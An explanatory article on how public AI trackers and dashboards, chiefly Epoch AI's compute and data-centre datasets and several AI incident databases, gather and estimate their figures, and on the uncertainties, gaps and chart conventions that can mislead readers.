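# Dashboards for AI risk and compute data: how they are built, what they show and where they mislead

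## What the trackers are and how a fact becomes a chart

An AI tracker is a public, up-to-date dataset of one kind of fact about artificial intelligence, such as the computing used to build each model or the harms that AI systems contributed to. A dashboard is a page that displays figures from one or more trackers as charts, counts, ranks or scores. Researchers, officials and journalists rely on both because AI companies publish only some of what they know about their systems, and governments have barely begun to require them to publish the rest. The trackers fall into four groups by subject: compute, incidents, company conduct and capability.

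### Who runs the trackers, and who pays

The best-known compute tracker belongs to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. That paper covered a little over 100 models. The current dataset has 3,731, according to its guide, *Records*, but only 1,429 of them (38%) have a value for training compute. Epoch also keeps datasets on chips, data centres and company finances.

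Epoch AI gets most of its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grants listed in Epoch's *Funders* add up to about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, and a little over $2 million from the other donors whose gifts carry an amount. Epoch also works under contract for organizations with a stake in its numbers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU AI Office, and it invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks. It discloses all this and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. The contracts probably matter more for its capability figures than for its compute estimates, since OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which Epoch scores OpenAI's models.

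Incident trackers are more numerous but have less funding. An incident is roughly an event that implicates an AI system in harm, though each tracker defines it differently. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, which archives its accidents to avoid repeating them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, launched the database publicly in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, according to its *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

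The AI Incident Database has received support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing organisation UL, and from grants such as the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for maintenance. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) put the collection at over 5,000 reports and appealed for sponsors among firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, offering them "direct input into the development of the database". Such firms benefit when AI looks risky, so the entry criteria are worth watching, although nothing suggests that sponsors have influenced them. A more immediate weakness is the database's reliance on one editor. Its *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. The number of incidents added in a given month must therefore depend partly on how much time Atherton has.

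The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took the opposite approach and automated nearly all the work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which entered its first phase in 2023 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups the world's news articles into events, and language models then sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The system takes in about 1,000 events a day. The same document gives the number identified as incidents or hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

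AIAAIC, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is the creation of Charlie Pownall. He began it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* it grew into an open, public-interest repository. At one time it kept its data on impacts for "Premium Members", so subscribers may have borne some of the cost. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is younger and collects nothing of its own. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, introduced it as a proof of concept that runs the AI Incident Database's reports through a language model, which labels each one by type of risk and severity of harm. It now covers 1,600 incidents, by the count in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

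Two trackers of company conduct are easy to confuse. In the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since December 2024, a panel of outside experts gives the leading companies letter grades for their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its largest donor is the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University launched in October 2023, scores how much developers disclose, so a company that is open about poor practices could still score well.

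The two most prominent capability trackers measure different things. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donor-funded non-profit that became independent in 2023, gives models tasks, mostly in software. It reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch's Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

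### The dashboards that republish them

Most people see these figures second-hand. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report first published in 2017, compiles charts from many trackers and has commissioned work from Epoch AI. Our World in Data, a non-profit that works with Oxford researchers and is funded by grants and readers' donations, featured Epoch's compute data as early as 2022, according to Epoch's founding announcement.

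Two newer dashboards deal with risk more directly. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, presented a site that places MIT's collections of risks, incidents, laws and policies side by side under one scheme of seven risk domains. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving helped to fund it. Coefficient Giving also supports Epoch and, under its old name, supported the AI Incident Database. A change in its priorities would affect several of these projects at once, though the shared funding is not evidence of bias in their numbers. The other dashboard is an observatory by GLOBAÏA, a science-visualisation group, which combines capability, incident, market and opinion data. In GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight*, two fast-moving series refresh automatically each month and staff update the others from time to time, so neighbouring charts, each with its own date, can differ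 in age by months.

### From an event to a conclusion

A point on one of these charts has usually passed through five steps, and errors can enter at each one: something happens, someone discloses or notices it, a tracker records or estimates it, a dashboard displays it, and a reader draws a conclusion.

Errors can start with the event being recorded, because events rarely have clear boundaries. For example, a developer may train a large base model, and another firm may then build its own model on top of it. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the later model's total includes the base model's compute. This is sensible for judging a single model, but anyone who adds up the whole column to find the industry's total compute will count some training runs twice.

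Most facts drop out at the disclosure stage. McGregor argues that companies understand their own failures best but have the strongest reason not to write them down, because a plaintiff's lawyers could use the record in court. Journalists fill some of the gap, but Atherton told TIME that they cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. A missing report therefore doesn't mean that no incident happened. Likewise, a blank compute field means that Epoch had too little information for an estimate, and the model could be large or small.

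Trackers can record one event as two. The OECD's software attaches news articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news when a court case opens could therefore be counted again. Labels can also be wrong. To check its language model's classifications, the MIT team compared them with expert judgement on 10 incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes this pilot as groundwork for a larger study. Ten cases can reveal a confusing category but are too few to establish an error rate for 1,600.

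A dashboard can mislead even when its records are accurate, depending on which records it shows. GLOBAÏA states that it displays one incident per failure mode per year and that the OECD's full record exceeds 14,000 entries. The number of points in a year therefore reflects how many failure modes the designers listed and how many of those had an example, and it could stay level while incidents doubled. Definitions also vary. "Frontier model" means one of the top five by training compute at release in Epoch AI's guide to its records, but one of the top ten in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

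An official who wants to know how many models a law would cover if it applied above a certain amount of training compute might count the dots above that line on a chart. The count will probably be too low. Epoch AI cautioned about its own projections of model counts that, as the frontier moves past a threshold, more of the models above it are ones that their makers never documented publicly or that Epoch did not consider notable enough to list. Such cautions generally appear in the text around a chart. The Navigator lets users export any chart as an image for a report or a slide, and the image may well be used without that text.

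### Units, ranges and axes

Compute charts count floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a basic step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI counts 3.1 × 4.2 + 5.3 as two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. It lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros.

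FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second measures its speed, so the two are related like distance and speed in travel. Nvidia's V100 chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second for one common number format. At that speed, it would complete about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, but large training runs reach only about 30–50% of peak in practice. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, so it helps to check which one each figure refers to before comparing them.

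Many entries have margins of error far wider than the few per cent typical of opinion polls. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels on its model records have stood for 90% intervals, which are ranges that the estimator believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. An entry of 10²⁴ FLOP labelled "Likely" therefore has an estimated 90% chance of being between 10²³ and 10²⁵. The label is based on whichever is least certain of a model's compute, its size and the size of its training data, which is usually the compute.

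These ranges look deceptively small on a logarithmic axis, where equal multiples take up equal space, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Compute charts can hardly do without such an axis. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Over four years that is a factor of 625, and on an ordinary axis the early models would all sit near the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, steady growth appears as a straight line, but a threefold error moves a dot by only about half the distance between one power of ten and the next. A "Speculative" dot could belong about one and a half powers of ten higher or lower.

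### Measured, estimated and self-reported figures

Two dots that look the same on a chart may rest on very different evidence. A measured figure here means one from someone outside the company who ran the test or made the count, as when METR or Epoch AI evaluates a model. A self-reported figure is one that a company measured and published about itself. An estimate is an outsider's inference from partial evidence. Epoch's training compute figure for GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, is an estimate. Epoch rates it "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports that give only a rough idea of the hardware and how long it ran.

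In practice the kinds mix. Meta reported using 1,720,320 hours of chip time to train Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023. From those hours and an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran, Epoch AI estimates that training took about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A different method, based on the size of the model and its training data, gives 8.4 × 10²³. The two estimates agree to within a tenth, but both depend on what Meta chose to publish.

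Epoch AI's confidence label describes how much Epoch had to guess, assuming the company told the truth. Epoch marks a value "Confident" when the developer reported it directly, reasoning that this leaves little room for error, but a careful outside estimate can earn the same label. To find out where a number came from, a user has to check the separate estimation method field and the notes beside it.

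An incident total counts the entries that a tracker's software or editors accepted. A total of 14,000 is an exact count of those entries, but at best a rough guide to how often AI harmed someone.

How a compute figure was estimated can determine whether an analysis is valid. For some models whose makers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, using the compute that other models needed to reach similar scores. A researcher who includes those models in a plot of benchmark scores against compute will find a relationship that Epoch's method created. Epoch advises leaving them out, and researchers can use the estimation-method field to identify them.

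## Estimating the compute used to train a model

If a developer publishes a figure for training compute, Epoch AI copies it into the database, but developers almost never do this for the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it attributed only one of the figures, for Inflection-2, directly to an announcement by the developer. For most of the others it used one of three methods, given here roughly from most to least reliable: counting operations, estimating from the hardware or, when the developer had disclosed very little, inferring compute from the model's test scores.

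Even a reported figure can need interpretation. Inflection-2's developer reported that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 scored better than Inflection-2, which had used 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch assumed the newer model had used at least as much and entered 10²⁵. This is a sensible guess, though a better model doesn't have to use more compute. The higher figure was enough to put Inflection-2.5 on the list.

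### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and Epoch AI gives the resulting rule of thumb as:

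training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

A language model's training examples are tokens. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it in a single pass over 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the higher of the two estimates quoted earlier for that model. Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP. For about 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list. Training the newer model took 45 times as much compute because it is about six times as large and had nearly eight times as much data.

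The short formula is only approximate. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in today's language models, and got about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the paper's 213 million parameters and the same 7.5 billion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40% more. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in most other entries.

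A larger error can come from the parameter count. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula should include only those active parameters. If a developer advertises 400 billion parameters but only 40 billion are active, using the advertised number will overstate compute tenfold. The estimate also covers only the training data that the developer has described, so it omits any later training stage that the developer doesn't disclose.

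### Working from the hardware

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that they actually reached. Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developer, OpenAI, wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for one day. OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

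2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Only the chip-days in this calculation came from OpenAI's account of the training. At 50% utilisation, the upper end of Epoch's typical range, the total would be two-thirds higher, at 1.35 × 10²². The number format can affect the estimate more. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 for a week, but not which format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch reckons these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

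Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation, the share of the chips' peak output that does useful work on the model, is nearly always an assumption. By Epoch's own count, its database has a utilisation value for only 63 of 3,731 models, and a number of chips for 860. Some of those 63 values may not be independent evidence, because they may have been calculated from compute estimates. The 41.9% recorded for Llama 2 70B probably was, since it equals a total of 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP divided by the chips' peak output over the reported hours.

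Newer training methods make it less reliable to assume that chips run at the usual 30–50% of their peak speed. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training rewards the good ones. Producing answers uses chips less efficiently than reading text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800 chips. For reinforcement learning, they gave 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, a difference that suggests how little anyone outside the companies knows. If chips spend half their time on ordinary training at 40% and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, the average is 25%, and an analyst who assumes 40% throughout will overstate the total compute by 60%.

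Sometimes the only available evidence of a model's training compute is how much the training cost. Anthropic suggested that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and listed the model at 3.4 × 10²⁵. The low end of that range is barely above the list's cut-off.

The training compute figure for Grok 4, the top entry on most compute charts, is partly an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since. To perform Epoch's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch's typical range. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain this, or Epoch may have based the two estimates on different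 assumptions. I would not put much weight on a comparison between Grok 4 and a model whose estimated compute is within a factor of two of it.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When neither the parameter count nor hardware details are available for a closed model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, since scores start low, climb as compute grows and level off near the maximum. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

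To test the method, Epoch hid the compute of models it already knew about and tried to recover it from their scores. These are four of the results:

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

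The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This result comes from only seven comparisons, four of them on Llama 3 models. The test could only use models with known compute, so it is unclear whether the errors are similar for closed models. For Qwen2.5 72B, the error was large enough to put the estimate above 10²⁵ FLOP when the actual figure was below it.

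Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ widely. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmarks. When Epoch estimated the cost of the same training run, it put the hardware at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Even the smallest cluster and the shortest time give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation and the chip's 16-bit peak. A later copy of Epoch's data on *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard about data centres and electricity, gives 10²⁶·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁶, which is six times the benchmark figure.

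The ranking changed as well. In the mid-2025 list, Grok 3 had about seven times the compute of GPT-4.5, but in the later copy GPT-4.5 is slightly ahead. Neither company had retrained its model between the two, so anyone who cites such a ranking should give the date of the data.

Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on that extra computation, so the curves would give wrong estimates. Epoch also declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because developers learn over time to get better scores from the same compute and the estimate would probably have been too high. Most leading models can now reason in this way and are newer than those used to fit the curves, so Epoch has lost its fallback for the models whose developers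 disclose least.

### How to read the confidence labels

Epoch AI's confidence labels depend on how much it had to assume, and range from "Confident" (within a factor of 3 either way) to "Speculative" (within a factor of about 31). If Epoch has to guess only the utilisation, the estimate stays "Confident", because the plausible range is narrow. MedBERT's estimate moves towards "Likely" because its number format is unreported. When Epoch has to guess both the hardware and how long it ran, the estimate is usually "Speculative".

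If a developer reports its compute exactly but describes its data only as "trillions" of tokens, the label will reflect the data and make the compute figure look less certain than it is. This probably affects a minority of records, since compute is usually the least certain field. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that a "Confident" label means the compute is well known. Epoch AI has a confidence status for 3,535 models but a compute figure for only 1,429, so at least 2,106 records have a status and no compute figure. A "Confident" label on one of these can only refer to the model's size or its data.

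Analysts who need something more exact can look for separate bounds. DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a repackaged copy of Epoch's files from March 2026, lists columns for the lower and upper bounds of training compute. However, DataHub lists the full file as having about 21,600 rows, roughly six times the number of models that Epoch reported a few months later. DataHub most likely counted lines of text, since Epoch's notes often run over several lines, but a reader could easily mistake the number for a count of models.

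### What the column leaves out

Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. The guide to estimation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the guide to records defines the main column as "pretrain + finetune". Adding the two columns may therefore count the same operations twice, while using only the main column may leave out fine-tuning. Epoch has filled in the separate column for only 260 models, so it can't resolve the inconsistency.

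For years, leaving post-training out of a compute estimate made little difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text, than in post-training, which covers everything afterwards. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make much larger post-training runs worthwhile. Epoch cites one estimate that developers could scale this type of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it within eight months.

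A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Including it would make small models' totals much larger than the compute used in their own training runs, while excluding it would let developers keep a good deal of computation out of the figure. The DataHub copy has a column for compute used on synthetic data, so an analyst can calculate the total both ways where Epoch has filled it in.

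The training compute column excludes experiments and abandoned models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, training compute is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model from scratch.

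Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Chips can do more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones, but 8-bit operations are less precise. For the H800, Denain and Wu used a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1,513 trillion at 8 bits. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits could record about 50% more compute on the same chips in the same time, assuming equal utilisation. Part of the growth in a long compute series may come from such changes.

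### Which models get in

The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. By a later count it held 3,731, of which 38% had compute figures. Epoch covers language and vision models since 2018 most thoroughly and has only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, so the database is not a representative sample of all AI models.

Many charts use a smaller set of "notable" models, which made up 1,128 of the 3,731 models. A model can qualify through citations, training cost, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or historical importance. Epoch AI's staff can also admit a model they consider equally notable. The citation threshold is over 5,000 in the documentation but still 1,000 on Epoch AI's public data page.

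Epoch's rules for which models count as notable can affect the trends in its data. To qualify by cost, a model must have cost at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch put the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million, so the threshold is now close to $5 million. As the largest runs grow, cheaper models become less likely to qualify on cost, and the average compute of notable models could rise even if most developers were spending the same as before. New models are also less likely to qualify through citations, which take years to build up. When a model family has several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute.

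For a study of compute trends in China, Epoch AI dropped its notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it. Anyone comparing countries should probably do the same. Data for recent months may also be incomplete, since Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add the rest.

### The missing frontier models

The 62% of models without a compute figure include many of the most important ones, so their absence matters more than if they were a random selection. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* warned in 2024 that looking only at models with known compute leaves out notable ones such as Claude 3 and the video generator Sora. Epoch AI's chart-making tool also omits any model that has no value to plot.

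Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP included 33 models, 8 of which had no compute estimate. Epoch included those 8, among them o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sora, because of their performance and their developers' resources. It named another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out being above it. As many as 55 of the models Epoch identified could therefore have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, which matters to anyone applying a legal threshold.

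The gap has since widened, and no closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a public compute estimate from Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. The eight largest runs on *Power & grid demand* include no GPT, Claude or Gemini model from 2026. Claude Opus 4 is also absent, although Epoch's earlier list put it at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to rank fourth. Either Epoch withdrew that speculative figure or the dashboard filters such figures out.

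After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined why the model's capabilities had jumped so far. One possible reason was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute, but the analysis could not settle this because it lacked reliable compute estimates for recent models.

When frontier models are missing from the data, growth tends to look slower than it is. If the largest runs had kept growing at Epoch's long-term rate of 5 times a year, the record in July 2026 would have been about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the compute used for Grok 4. A chart without that point would show no growth in the record since Grok 4. Developers that publish enough for an estimate also often have smaller budgets, so a trend line through the remaining points would partly reflect which developers still disclose. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example,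 each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI did on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu examined.

The largest runs may really have stopped growing for a while, but the indirect evidence suggests they didn't. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering users' questions, though, so the spending figure can't replace an estimate of a training run's compute.

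### Why a running maximum never falls

Some dashboards reduce all this to one line. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots a running maximum of Epoch's estimates, so each month shows the highest value up to then. If four successive models used 1, 4, 2 and 3 units of compute, the line would go 1, 4, 4, 4, because a new release can raise it but not lower it.

A running maximum of training compute leaves out GPT-5, which broke the pattern set by earlier GPT models. Each of those had used about 100 times the compute of the previous whole-numbered generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. The figures on *Power & grid demand* put it at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute.

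Epoch AI attributes the drop to post-training. It roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Instead, OpenAI appears to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Its total research compute probably still grew, as estimated spending on that compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A chart showing a fall in OpenAI's training compute would therefore not have meant that the company was scaling back.

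The model trained with the most compute is not always the best one. Epoch observed that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute record grew about fivefold each year. Readers who assume the best available systems used the record amount will overestimate their compute.

Errors in the estimates also bias a running maximum upwards. Suppose that ten models each used exactly 10²⁶ FLOP and that every estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the ten estimates will typically be nearly three times too high, and the line will follow that estimate. The error can be removed only by revising the estimate. Epoch's figure for Grok 3 went from 4.6 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025 to about 3 × 10²⁶ in the later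 copy, so a later snapshot can show a lower line than an earlier one for the same month.

Poleg notes that estimates can change, and describes frontier compute as still growing exponentially. His chart gives August 2026 as its latest observation. But if Grok 4 was still the largest known training run that September, the line must have been flat for about a year, and the August date shows only that the database had been updated. The chart would show both the drop at GPT-5 and the lack of estimates in 2026 if it plotted each release as its own point and marked every leading model without an estimate along the bottom.

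## Measuring chips and data centres

A developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but the data centre where it happens is much harder to hide. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch's data centre database, launched in November 2025, uses such evidence to estimate each site's power and then its computing capacity. For its chip datasets, Epoch starts mainly from chip makers' revenue to estimate how many chips exist, who owns them and which AI developers use them.

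All these figures describe capacity, meaning what the chips could do at full speed. They don't show how busy the chips are or how much computing went into any one model.

### Finding and examining a site

According to its *Methodology* for data centres, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. It also finds some by accident, as when it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's nearby. When it knows only the county, it searches satellite images for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch needs commercial images in which each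 pixel covers 30 cm or less.

Permits provide some details that a photograph can't show. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough backup to meet a site's peak demand, so the generators' combined power suggests the site's size, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Local governments also differ in what they put online, and for some sites no documents can be found. Epoch's other main source is companies' own statements about their sites, in reports, regulatory filings and social media posts.

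### From cooling equipment to power

Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how much equipment it can run. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

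facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power feeds the servers, storage and network equipment, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overheads. The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally a site's average energy use divided by that of its IT equipment. Epoch instead divides peak facility power capacity by peak IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

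A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the first step. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit for the building, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat removed, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of Epoch's estimate. However, both figures are for heat removal, and Epoch still has to assume a cooling overhead to estimate IT power.

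Epoch has true cooling capacities for only two sites, and its model's estimates were almost exact for both. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch adjusted the model using these same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the unit.

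Epoch thinks that 80% of its IT-power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 100 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent 90% range is a factor of about 1.5, much narrower than the factor of 3 Epoch allows for its "Confident" training-compute estimates.

The cooling model works only if someone identifies the equipment correctly. When Epoch first applied it to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error, such as one that overstated a site's power by 50%, might be harder to notice. The model can't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

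Epoch therefore looks for several sources on the same site. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, it has six, some based on reported power capacities and others on its own models. Their estimates of facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy figure. Epoch's power figures suggest that the site has eight buildings, so choosing 190 MW would have added 344 MW to the total.

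Other sites have wider ranges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ran from about 200 to 500 MW, and calls this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, because a range that wide would also be consistent with many other capacities.

### From power to chips

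If a company has disclosed how many chips a site contains, Epoch AI can calculate the power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the chip. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

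number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

It then converts the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

*AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), dividing the chips' combined peak speed by that of one H100. A version 7 TPU, Google's AI chip, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

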